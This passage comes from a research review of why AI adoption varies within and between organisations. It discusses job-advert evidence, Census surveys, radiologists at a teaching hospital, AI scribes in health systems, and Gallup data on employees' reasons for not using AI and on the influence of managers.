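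Schubert then used this pressure to estimate the effect of remote work, much as Dillon and colleagues used the Copilot lottery, and made two comparisons:

| Effect of 10 points more remote work on adverts mentioning generative AI | Simple association | Estimate using labour-market pressure | Average share of adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between firms | 0.035 points | 0.41 points | 0.09% |
| Between occupations in the same firm | 0.005 points | 0.71 points | 0.125% |

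The first row concerns differences between firms. The second bears more directly on uneven use inside a firm, because it compares jobs within the same company, such as analysts and technicians. It controls for how keen the whole company is on technology and how well each occupation suits AI in general. If the estimate is right, digital maturity can differ between jobs in one company, and the jobs that went remote were more ready for AI.

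But the estimates are suspiciously large. The average firm offered remote work in 6% of its adverts. If every 10 points of remote work added 0.41 points to the share of adverts mentioning generative AI, that 6% would account for 0.24 points, but the whole share was only 0.09%. The effect therefore can't be that large for firms in general. It might be for the firms that respond most to competition for staff, or the measure of pressure may reflect something besides remote work.

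For example, a firm in a city full of office jobs may hear more about AI from its neighbours, which may benefit its analysts more than its warehouse staff. Schubert found similar results with a different source of pressure, long commuting times. When technology firms were left out, the estimate between occupations held up, but the estimate between firms fell by about half. A related comparison of the same firm's adverts in different cities gave 0.83 points for every 10, or 0.53 without San Francisco, San Jose and Seattle. So the link isn't confined to the technology industry, but its size is uncertain.

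Digital maturity alone doesn't explain some of the results either. The estimated effect between firms was about two and a half times as large at companies that later required staff to return to the office. This is surprising, because a company that ended remote work probably benefited less from it. Schubert suggests that such companies turned to AI because remote work had made coordination difficult. However, fewer than 1% of the firms had a known office requirement, so those that did may be unusual.

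Job adverts also measure an employer's plans better than they measure use. At TV 2, where people experimented on their own, much of the AI use might never have appeared in an advert. An advert for a machine-learning specialist may also mention generative AI simply because the job involves it. This complicates another of Schubert's findings, that among firms with high task exposure, those that had hired for data science and machine learning in 2019 were more likely to post adverts mentioning generative AI. Their earlier skills may have helped them adopt it, or they may have kept hiring the same kind of specialist.

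### Three functions out of fifteen

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses where they use AI, in a supplement to one of its regular surveys that covers 15 business functions, such as finance, customer service and human resources (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers from November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function. Of these firms, 57% used it in three or fewer.

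The most common uses were in sales and marketing (52% of adopting firms), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Bonney and colleagues report that the least common uses were in distribution, production and sourcing. A company counted as an adopter may therefore have many AI users in marketing and none in its warehouse.

This is weak evidence of low digital maturity, because the 57% figure counts every firm equally and most American firms are small. A bakery with six employees may not have fifteen functions, and using AI for advertising, planning and its website may cover most of its office work. Task exposure could also explain the pattern across functions, since marketing involves a lot of writing and distribution involves moving goods.

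A firm's official adoption of AI also doesn't always match what its employees do. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. In some firms, workers used AI without any formal adoption, while other firms had adopted it but had no workers using it for their tasks. About 117,000 businesses responded to the survey, a response rate of only about 10%.

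The supplement has no index of digital records like the Danish one. It instead covers changes connected with AI, such as training, new workflows and investment in technology. Firms can make these changes after deciding to use AI, so the changes don't necessarily show that a firm was already mature. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, found that many firms had trained staff, developed new workflows and bought cloud services to accommodate AI. A researcher who measured these firms' maturity afterwards would find that mature firms use AI, even if none of them had been mature before adopting it.

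The same 2024 study found that firms without AI most often said it didn't apply to their business. A roofing company may keep few digital records and have little use for a chatbot because most of its work happens on roofs. Digitising its records wouldn't make a chatbot more useful. Pulito and colleagues reduced the effect of such differences in work by comparing firms in the same industry, but two units of one company can differ as much as two industries do.

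Digital maturity is therefore a reasonable explanation for some of the differences between firms, as long as it is defined separately from AI use. Within firms, the only direct support here is Schubert's comparison of occupations, which is about job adverts. A better test would record how each unit keeps its information before anyone there gets an AI tool, then track use through the logs. Even that would probably leave much unexplained at a company like TV 2, where the most technical unit was almost evenly split between people who used AI every day and people who didn't.

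## Hospitals: radiologists, clinical notes and tools that do not fit the working day

Some staff at TV 2 had no time to experiment with AI, but nobody measured how much that mattered. Workflow constraints are easier to study in hospitals, where doctors repeat the same few tasks many times a day in a fairly fixed order.

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital they call Urbanside. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching the radiologists work on over 1,000 cases. Three departments each had their own AI tool. One marked possible lung cancers on CT scans, one marked possible breast cancers on mammograms, and one estimated the age of children's bones from hand X-rays. None of the tools gave reasons for its results.

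### How radiologists read a lung scan

A chest radiologist looks for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They show up on a CT scan as white circles, but so do hundreds of normal pieces of bone and tissue. The radiologist scrolls through images of five-millimetre slices, then one-millimetre slices. A white spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. The radiologist also adjusts the contrast, measures each nodule and looks for it on earlier scans, because one that hasn't grown in five years is probably harmless.

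Radiologists clicked an icon to see what the AI had found only after reaching an independent judgement, as the regulators' rules required. The tool therefore couldn't shorten the first reading, and any time spent on its results was extra. The radiologists could not change this routine on their own, just as workers in the 66-firm Copilot experiment could not change their meetings on their own.

When the AI's results matched the radiologist's, the case was soon finished. In most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, the results differed, usually because the AI had marked spots that the radiologist had not. The chest radiologists then zoomed in on each spot, scrolled through the slices around it, changed the contrast and went back to the old scans. In one case the AI marked three extra spots, and the doctor rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Checking the AI's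 results was so routine for the chest radiologists that when the AI failed to load for one scan, a radiologist messaged the technician, phoned after getting no reply, and worked on another case while waiting.

### Why two departments set the AI aside

Breast radiologists also saw the AI's marks after their own reading. The marks usually differed from their findings, but the radiologists mostly glanced at them and dismissed them. Each radiologist evaluated over 100 patients a day, at less than three minutes per case on average. Lebovitz and colleagues didn't time the extra checks, but at one minute per case, they would add an hour and forty minutes to a day of 100 cases.

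Checking the AI's results would also have helped the breast radiologists less than the chest radiologists. The chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and the AI gave them more places to look. The breast radiologists found it hardest to decide whether an abnormality was malignant, and an unexplained mark on the image gave them little help with that. Many marks were on things they had already seen and judged harmless, such as scars.

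Radiologists in the children's department were also short of time, and they had little to check the AI against. They estimated bone age by comparing an X-ray with a textbook that had one standard image for each year of age. The AI gave more precise answers, such as 11 years and 8 months. In one case, a radiologist put a child's bone age at 8 or 9 and the AI put it between 9 and 10. The radiologist checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept the original answer. The hospital hadn't installed available software that could have highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind the AI's estimate.

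Attitudes to AI explain little of this contrast. Lebovitz and colleagues found no significant differences in attitude between the departments, which were all positive about new technology. Senior and junior radiologists also used the tools in similar ways. The breast radiologists had a low opinion of their own tool, but they had spent years checking its marks for little benefit, so their opinion was probably as much a result of the poor fit as a cause of low use.

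Radiologists in all three departments opened the AI's results, but only the chest radiologists regularly let the results affect their diagnoses. A usage log that counted clicks would not have shown this difference, because use would have looked high in all three departments.

The departments differed in their tools, images and diseases as well as in time pressure, so the study can't establish which difference mattered most. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors: how far the AI could reduce a doctor's uncertainty, how much time the doctor had, and how much other evidence was available for checking. They also couldn't tell whether ignoring the AI harmed patients, because they lacked full information about what happened to them later.

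### Radiology AI since 2019

The Urbanside tools are now out of date. According to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, radiology AI now matches or exceeds physicians' performance, although the number of radiologists is still growing. When a more accurate tool disagrees with a radiologist, the case is more worth checking, but a radiologist with 100 patients has no more time to check it than before.

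One response is to give the doctor and the AI separate jobs, as Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar argue in an editorial described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* sets out their three options. The AI could gather background from the patient's records before the radiologist interprets the image. The radiologist could interpret the image and leave the AI to draft the report. Or the AI could handle routine cases alone and pass difficult ones to a radiologist, so that radiologists would not have to check the routine cases.

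Rajpurkar, who has a company in the field, told Radiology Today that the current evidence comes from fairly narrow tools and that more general models might change how doctors work with AI. Urbanside is therefore better evidence about the effects of time pressure and checking than about how radiologists use AI today.

### AI that writes the doctor's notes

Many hospitals have given AI scribes, a more recent technology, to thousands of clinicians at once. With the patient's consent, a scribe records the conversation during a visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. Unlike the Urbanside tools, a scribe can replace some of the doctor's own work.

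Several health systems have published figures on how much their clinicians use AI scribes. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2025) describes how Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville switched one on for more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 emergency departments at Inova Health System in Virginia. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) covers physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) who had chosen to use a scribe.

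*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment* (Merlino, Blue and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Cleveland Clinic required clinicians to attend training before they got access to the scribe. Some of its authors work for the company that makes the scribe. In *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*, Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) followed physicians at an unnamed academic health network.

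| Health system | Clinicians | Used it at least once | How much people used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Over 2,400 with access | About half, within 11 weeks | 20.1% of all visit notes, including those of non-users |
| Inova emergency departments | 329 | About half | 16.2% of notes for the median user |
| UCSF | 310 who chose to adopt it | Not reported | 58.7% of visits on average |
| Cleveland Clinic | 5,748 who attended training | 84% | 70% of visits, among people who had used it at least 50 times |
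| Unnamed academic network | 1,868 | Nearly all, within 14 months | Nearly 80 notes a month after a year |

The figures in the last column cover different groups of people, so they can't be used to rank the health systems. For example, the Cleveland figure leaves out anyone who gave up before reaching 50 visits.

Use also varied widely within a single specialty. Among the Inova emergency clinicians who used the scribe, a quarter used it for at most 4.2% of their notes and another quarter for at least 31.3%. Some of this spread may be because 31 of them got access before the main launch. The paper's note counts are inconsistent, so these percentages are approximate.

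Specialties differ mainly in how much they use the scribe. In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, primary care physicians and other specialists started using it at similar rates, but primary care physicians went on to produce 80 to 100 AI notes a month, while the others produced 20 to 25. These counts don't measure the share of visits for which doctors use the scribe, so a doctor who relies on it more can still produce fewer notes. For example, a surgeon who sees 50 patients a month and uses it for half of them would produce 25 notes, while a family doctor who sees 300 and uses it for a third would produce 100.

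Aslim and colleagues think the other specialists used the scribe less because they had fewer visits and it suited their work less well, not because its output was worse. They point out that both groups kept 80% to 85% of the AI's text unchanged. However, that figure covers only the notes physicians kept, which came from about 29% of sessions. Men and women used the scribe about equally, whereas use differed by gender in Denmark and at the Chinese technology company.

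*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across five health systems. About 24% of primary care clinicians had adopted an AI scribe, compared with 19% of surgical specialists. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient care, and those in primary care saved 27 minutes. Among clinicians with usage data, 577 used the scribe for at least half of their notes and 780 for fewer.

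### Who stopped, and why

At Vanderbilt, 191 of the 1,223 people who had used the scribe (16%) had not used it in the previous 30 days, though some of them may have seen few patients that month. About a year after the launch at Inova, 20 of the 222 clinicians who had used the scribe (9%) had stopped. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, found that 136 of the 376 who had tried a scribe (36%) had stopped. But these doctors reported using 34 different products, and a survey may attract people with strong opinions.

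Wright and colleagues gathered reasons for limited use from clinicians' feedback, a survey and visits to clinics. Some people had never tried the scribe because it didn't support their Android phones. Others didn't know it was available, had no time to set it up, thought their existing method worked well, or were reluctant to use AI for their notes.

People who had tried it gave different reasons. Some took longer to edit the draft than to write a note in their usual way. Others wrote each note by copying the patient's previous one and updating it, which the scribe didn't support. The drafts could be too long, contain errors or be in the wrong style. Some clinicians found that the scribe worked better for patients with a single problem than for those with many. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* reported that the software was less useful with patients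 who didn't speak English.

Most of these are workflow constraints, but the list also includes lack of familiarity and negative attitudes. Wright and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason, so the list can't show which reasons matter most.

### When checking costs more than writing

As with the clerk who checks a chatbot's letter, the time spent checking can cancel out what a scribe saves. Suppose that a scribe saves a doctor four minutes of writing per visit. If the doctor needs three minutes to check and correct the draft, the scribe saves one minute. If the doctor needs five, it wastes one. In general,

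time saved per visit = writing time avoided − checking time

and the break-even point is where the two are equal.

The time needed to check the scribe's note depends on the visit, so it can make sense to use the scribe for only some patients. Suppose two doctors each see 20 patients a day, and checking takes three minutes after a simple visit and five after a complicated one.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
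|---|---|---|
| Simple visits | 12 | 4 |
| Complicated visits | 8 | 16 |
| Time saved by using the scribe for every visit | 4 minutes | −12 minutes |
| Time saved by using it for simple visits only | 12 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Best share of visits | 60% | 20% |

A log would show Doctor A using the scribe three times as much as Doctor B, although both know it equally well and both are making the best choice. This is close to a difference in task exposure, since Doctor B has fewer suitable visits. But the AI could draft notes for the other visits too, and they are unsuitable because of the time needed to check those notes.

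The time it takes to learn the scribe also matters. If it takes an hour, Doctor A recovers that hour in five working days and Doctor B in fifteen. A hospital doctor with the same mix as Doctor B, but who sees patients in a clinic only one day a week, would need fifteen weeks.

Digital scribes seem to save doctors little time on average. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a study of 3,442 physicians in which scribe users cut their time in notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Non-users in the same setting also cut theirs, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so scribe users saved only 12 seconds more per visit. With an average saving that small, some doctors probably lose time when they use a scribe.

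Time savings also differ between similar workplaces. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that a scribe was associated with 73 fewer seconds of documentation per patient. At Inova, Kashiouris and colleagues found no difference in editing time between AI notes and ordinary notes by the same clinicians. But they did not count the time spent composing ordinary notes, which is the time a scribe is meant to save.

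The UCSF study supports the break-even explanation more directly. For each additional 10% of visits in which physicians used the scribe, they spent about half a minute less on documentation per scheduled hour. Most of the time saved came from physicians who had been slow at documentation before. A fast writer has less writing time to save but still has to read the whole draft, so the scribe may not be worth using for them even if it helps a slower colleague.

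At Inova, 82% of patients gave the top rating for how well the doctor had listened when the doctor used the scribe, compared with 77% when the doctor didn't. A doctor who values this benefit may sensibly use the scribe even when it takes a little longer.

### Telling a constraint from a habit

A doctor who avoids an AI scribe because checking its notes takes too long is responding to a workflow constraint. The doctor shows procedural inertia if a new version halves the checking time and they still avoid the scribe without reconsidering.

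Asking doctors isn't a reliable way to find out how much time the scribe saves each of them. At UCSF, 86.5% of the surveyed physicians thought it had reduced their documentation time, but there was no overall association between the reduction they perceived and the reduction in the records. If users can't judge how much time they are saving, doctors who have never used the scribe probably can't judge how much they would save either.

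Better evidence would come from observing how use changes when a constraint is removed. For example, suppose that 50% of a hospital's iPhone owners tried the scribe within three months of getting access, and that the hospital later adds support for Android. If 45% of Android owners try it in their first three months, the phone was the main obstacle. If only 10% do, something else is holding most of them back, perhaps habit or not knowing about the change. The hospital would therefore need to tell Android owners about the change first, and to compare people in the same specialty.

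A hospital could also measure each doctor's break-even point by asking doctors to use the scribe on randomly chosen days for a month and recording their total time on notes. It could then let them choose whether to keep using it. If a doctor had saved two minutes per visit but went back to typing, inertia would be a likely explanation, as long as the doctor's notes were equally accurate with the scribe and the doctor didn't object to AI or to recording patients. Doctors who stopped because they had lost time would have made a sensible choice.

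None of these hospital studies included such a test, so they provide much stronger evidence for workflow constraints than for inertia as an explanation. Kashiouris and colleagues mention habit as a possible reason for low use but say they can't test it. Their follow-up offers a hint that habit may have mattered. About a year after the launch, 77% of the clinicians still using the scribe used it for more than 40% of their notes. If emergency visits were no quieter or simpler than before, they can't fully explain the earlier low use. But the software may have improved, and the follow-up figure excludes clinicians who had stopped using it. The earlier figure may also be too low if it includes notes from before clinicians had access.

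The Cleveland Clinic trained almost everyone, offered support around the clock and gave department heads figures on their staff's progress. Even so, only 73% of trained clinicians in the most complex specialties ever used the scribe, compared with 85% in the main group. Merlino and colleagues say that the AI still needed work for some of those specialties, so more encouragement might not have closed the gap.

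People who ignore an AI tool for good reason can also go on ignoring it out of habit after the tool has improved, with no visible change in their behaviour. The breast radiologists at Urbanside learned over several years that their AI's marks were rarely worth examining, while its maker kept releasing improved versions. A radiologist who dismisses every mark could not notice when the marks became useful. To find out whether that had happened, a hospital could reduce some radiologists' daily caseload and ask them to examine every mark for a few weeks, then see whether they continued once their normal workload returned.

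## American employees whose employers supply AI: reasons for not using it, and the part played by managers

Usage records can't show whether a doctor ignores a tool out of habit or for a good reason, but researchers can at least ask employees for their reasons in a survey. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees about AI. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the answers of those whose employers had introduced AI.

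Among American employees whose employers supply AI, 67% of leaders used it at least a few times a week, as did 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors, who are responsible only for their own work. Kemp attributes the differences to the kind of work people do, because leaders and managers more often work at desks and spend their time writing, planning and analysing. But rank leaves much of the variation unexplained, since a third of leaders didn't use AI that often and nearly half of individual contributors did.

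Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* counts an employer as having AI if the employee says that, to the best of their knowledge, it has introduced AI tools to improve how the organisation works. Someone who has never heard of the company's chatbot is therefore left out, so Gallup probably misses the non-users who are least familiar with AI. A delivery driver who knows that the company plans its routes with AI is counted, even if the driver has no AI tool to use.

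### The reasons people give

Kemp reports how many non-users and infrequent users gave each of these reasons:

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% | 1.3 |
| Concerned about privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% | 1.1 |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% | 1.7 |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% | 1.8 |

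Non-users chose an average of 1.7 of these four reasons, about 1.4 times as many as infrequent users. The two groups differ by more than that ratio on ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness, so these reasons distinguish people who never use AI from those who sometimes do. Privacy concerns and a preference for the current way of working are common in both groups and distinguish them poorly.

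Kemp gives no figures for frequent users. If 38% of them also worry about privacy, that worry can't explain why some people use AI every day and others once a month.

Of the reasons employees give for not using AI, only ethical opposition is clearly an attitude. Most of the others fit more than one explanation. Employees may prefer their present way of working out of habit, or because AI slows them down, as when a doctor loses time correcting an AI scribe's notes. A privacy concern may come from a company rule or from the employee's own unease. People who doubt that AI can help may have jobs it doesn't suit, or may not know what it can do.

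Danish workers mostly said they didn't use ChatGPT because they lacked training or their employers restricted it, but Humlum and Vestergaard's question, unlike Gallup's, left out people who thought ChatGPT useless. In *Why your employees aren't using AI*, Jones (2026) reports that Gallup's non-users also mentioned feeling unprepared and fearing that AI would replace them.

### Whether attitudes cause non-use or justify it

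Someone who has never got round to trying AI may give an objection when a pollster asks for a reason. If an attitude keeps people from using AI, those who hold it should use AI less than similar people who don't, and changing the attitude should change their use.

Fear of losing one's job doesn't appear to explain why employees don't use AI, since those who see a greater risk tend to use it more. In Gallup's panel, Makridis found that people who thought technology or AI was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years were 9 to 15 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. People who used it at work put the chance at 25% on average, compared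 with 18% among those who didn't. Among users in the same broad occupation and demographic group, those who used it ten more hours a week put the chance 3.2 percentage points higher on average.

Using AI may well create the fear of displacement, since a programmer who watches it write good code learns how much of the job it can do. Makridis also compared the same workers at different times. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, he reports that frequent use raised this fear by 6.8 points less among workers who felt most respected at work. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) puts the overall link between frequent use and fear at about 3 to 13 points.

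Fear of losing their jobs could also lead people to take up AI to keep pace. Either way, fear doesn't look like a major reason for avoiding AI. It may still deter some people without this showing in the average, if a larger number of anxious people use AI.

Distrust has better experimental support as a cause of non-use. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of Alibaba's customer service, cites experiments in which people abandoned algorithms after minor mistakes and others in which people were less reluctant to use them if they could adjust the output. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also describes experiments in which people trusted computers too much. In several others, people relied more on a system if they had heard or seen that it was more accurate. Distrust can reduce use, but it often depends on what people have learned about the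 tool. Gallup's non-users have little experience of AI at work, so any distrust they feel must come mainly from elsewhere, such as news stories or private use.

Expected time savings seem to matter too. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people could do simple tasks with AI or alone. Whichever they chose, they often said it was faster. Some gave other reasons, and one said using AI felt like cheating. The paper concludes that expected time savings drove the choice. However, people were explaining a choice they had already made, which is also the weakness of Gallup's data.

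Ethical opposition is harder to assess, because none of these experiments changed people's ethical views and then measured their use of AI. Employees may also be more willing to tell a pollster about ethical objections than about some other motives, such as worry about looking incompetent. That worry may still reduce use, since the freelancers in Almog's experiment relied less on AI when an evaluator could see them doing so.

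Differences in AI use that seem to come from attitudes can also reflect differences in jobs. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 27.8% of Democrats used AI frequently in late 2025, compared with 22.5% of Republicans. The gap disappeared when they accounted for education, industry and occupation, so it may not reflect distrust of technology, even though Republicans report less trust in scientists. Party is only a rough guide to what people think of AI, so this result doesn't rule out attitudes as a cause, but it suggests caution about using them to explain differences between groups.

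Makridis found that about a quarter of the people in Gallup's panel who used AI once a year or less were using it more often by the next survey they answered. These may not have been the people with ethical objections, though. In the trial at a large European bank, Alfaro et al. plan to look separately at "laggards", employees who have access but haven't made AI part of their work. If a short training session or an email gets these employees started, their earlier objections probably weren't decisive.

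### Systems and managers

Kemp also compared employees who strongly agreed with certain statements about their workplace with those who didn't:

| Statement | Frequent use if they strongly agreed | Frequent use otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| AI fits well with the systems and processes I use | 88% | 55% |
| My manager actively supports the use of AI | 78% | 44% |
| My organisation supports experimenting with AI | 72% | 44% |
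| My organisation has clear AI policies | 68% | 47% |

The result for systems fits the workflow explanation. In Makridis's choice model, a supportive manager could increase AI use by giving clearer guidance or making mistakes feel less dangerous.

The figures on whether AI fits employees' systems are odd, though. Even employees who didn't strongly agree that it did used AI more than the average individual contributor (55% against 46%). Unless more than a fifth of employees were leaders, those who strongly agreed and those who didn't must together have used AI more than the workforce they came from. Many non-users probably didn't answer the question, perhaps because it is hard to judge how well a tool fits your work if you have never used it. The comparison may therefore mostly cover people who already use AI at least a little.

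Gallup calls manager support the "strongest driver" of widespread adoption, but one survey can't establish that. Using AI may itself lead employees to see their manager as supportive. Someone who uses it every day has probably discussed it with their manager and received some encouragement, while a colleague who never uses it may not know what the same manager thinks. Gallup also sells management advice, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

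The respondents also work for many different employers. If every supportive manager worked at company A, where 78% of people use AI frequently, and every other manager worked at company B, where 44% do, the gap would match the one Kemp reports even if managers' support had no effect on AI use. Gallup's data can't show how much of the gap comes from differences between employers.

*Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by surveying 2,257 employees of a single global consulting firm, 56% of whom used AI in their work. People who felt safer asking questions and admitting mistakes were more likely to use AI, but among users, this psychological safety didn't predict how often or how long they had used it. This resembles the finding at Microsoft that a manager's own use was more closely linked to trying an agent than to staying with it. Because the employees reported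 both their feelings and their AI use, the survey can't rule out that using AI made people feel more confident.

Managers may support AI less when they fear it will displace workers. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. The videos presented evidence that AI displaces workers, evidence that it raises productivity, or neutral facts about AI companies. The displacement video lowered managers' intentions to adopt AI or argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two-thirds of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average.

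The productivity video made no difference on average, probably because most managers already liked AI, but it made managers whose teams used AI little keener to promote it. This partly supports the familiarity explanation, although the Danish experiment found no detectable effect of information on workers' actual use. Merritt and colleagues measured intentions straight after the video, and managers may forget it by the following week. Still, the result is a reason not to dismiss job fears, because a manager's fear might reduce use across the whole team, even though employees who fear for their jobs tend to use AI more.

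A proper test of managers' influence would choose at random which managers encourage their teams to use AI. *Incentive Structures for AI Technology Adoption*, a registered trial at a multinational manufacturer, comes close. The researchers randomly assign whole engineering teams and measure adoption from usage logs. But they both offer engineers incentives and encourage managers to help, so it may be hard to tell which had an effect.

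### What a clear strategy might mean

Makridis's panel covers more than 30,000 employees between 2023 and early 2026. Those who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI were about 27 percentage points more likely to use it frequently. This estimate adjusts for personal characteristics such as age and education, the survey date and several opinions about the workplace. By comparison, a one-standard-deviation rise in trust in leadership went with an increase of only 1.6 points.

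However, the analysis doesn't account for whether the employer had any AI, and a company without AI is unlikely to have a clear strategy for using it. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 41% of employees had an employer with AI in February 2026, and that 28% of all employees used AI frequently. Makridis reports that 26% of employees said there was a clear strategy.

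Suppose that half of the people at employers with AI use it frequently, whether or not they see a clear strategy. To reach 28% overall, 12.7% of everyone else must do so. If everybody who reports a strategy works at an employer with AI, 50% of them are frequent users. The remaining 74% of employees are made up of 15% at employers with AI and 59% at employers without it, so their rate is

(15 × 50 + 59 × 12.7) / 74 ≈ 20%

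The gap in this example is 30 points, even though strategy has no effect. Makridis's 27-point estimate covers several years and adjusts for personal characteristics, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But much of that estimate could reflect which employers have AI.

People who use AI may also be more likely to notice a strategy. For example, a company might send the same strategy memo to 100 employees, 30 of whom use AI frequently. If 15 of the frequent users and 14 of the others remember it, and only those 29 say the company has a clear strategy, then frequent users make up 52% of the people who say so and 21% of those who don't. This 31-point gap comes entirely from who remembered the memo.

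Makridis acknowledges that answers about strategy partly reflect a person's role and the communication that reaches them. Graduates, for example, were about 10 points more likely to report a clear strategy than people without any college education. Humlum and Vestergaard reduced a similar problem in Denmark by using coworkers' reports of an employer's policy. Makridis couldn't do this because the panel doesn't identify employers.

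Makridis also followed people who changed jobs, but to study their engagement, burnout and job satisfaction, not whether they used AI more after moving to an employer with a clear strategy. Among these people, frequent AI use without a clear strategy was associated with more burnout, and a clear strategy appeared to offset most of the increase. The estimated offset is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance.

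Employees' reports of a clear strategy were most closely linked to recent, meaningful feedback at work. Makridis suggests that employees infer the strategy from how managers communicate day to day, rather than from formal announcements. If so, two colleagues with different managers could disagree about whether their company has a clear strategy, which could help explain why they use AI differently. Checking this would require answers from several people in each firm. *Making Workers AI Ready*, a registered trial due to end in May 2027, should provide better evidence on clear rules because it tests whether information and transparent AI policies increase workers' use of AI.

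### Why the findings on rank seem to conflict

Gallup's leaders used AI more often than their juniors, but early-career users of ChatGPT sent more messages than executives. At Microsoft, engineers one grade above the middle were likelier than junior engineers to try a coding agent. These results measure different things:

| Source | People compared | Measure | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemp | Employees of many organisations with AI | Use at least a few times a week | Leaders |
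| *How Organizations Use AI* | Active ChatGPT users in the same firm | Messages a week | Early-career staff |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Engineers at Microsoft | First use of a coding agent | Engineers just above mid-level |
| Reich and colleagues | Employees of one consulting firm | Any use of AI | Directors |

The first two rows can both be true because the ChatGPT study counted messages only from active users, so junior employees who sent none didn't lower the average. Suppose that 67 of 100 leaders use AI and send 10 messages a week each, while 46 of 100 junior employees use it and send 23 each. More leaders would use AI, but the juniors would send 1,058 messages a week and the leaders 670.

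Individual contributors can be at any stage of their careers. The term covers both a nurse with thirty years' experience who manages nobody and a new graduate in marketing. Age and rank seem to be related to AI use in opposite ways. In Makridis's panel, people ten years older were about 2 points less likely to use AI frequently, yet leaders, who are probably older than most employees, used it more.

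Similar patterns appeared inside the consulting firm. Reich and colleagues found that 70% of directors used AI, compared with 58% of managers, 50% of consultants and 57% of analysts, the most junior group. Among experience groups, staff in their first year were the most likely to use AI, at 62%, compared with 53% of those with at least ten years' experience. *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI* (2025), which uses the same survey, found that the differences by rank were statistically significant but that those by experience could be due to chance. Directors reported hardly any more psychological safety than other staff, so it doesn't explain why more of them used AI.

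Juniors could be the heaviest users of a chatbot and still be slower than senior colleagues to try an agent. A trainee takes little risk in asking a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar term, but a junior engineer may struggle to check hundreds of lines of code from an agent.

Part of the national gap in AI use by rank is between people who work for different employers. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51% of all American leaders used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, about twice the 26% of individual contributors who did. Among people whose employers had AI, leaders were only about 1.5 times as likely as individual contributors to be frequent users in February. Within the consulting firm, rank explained only about 1% of the variation in whether people used AI.
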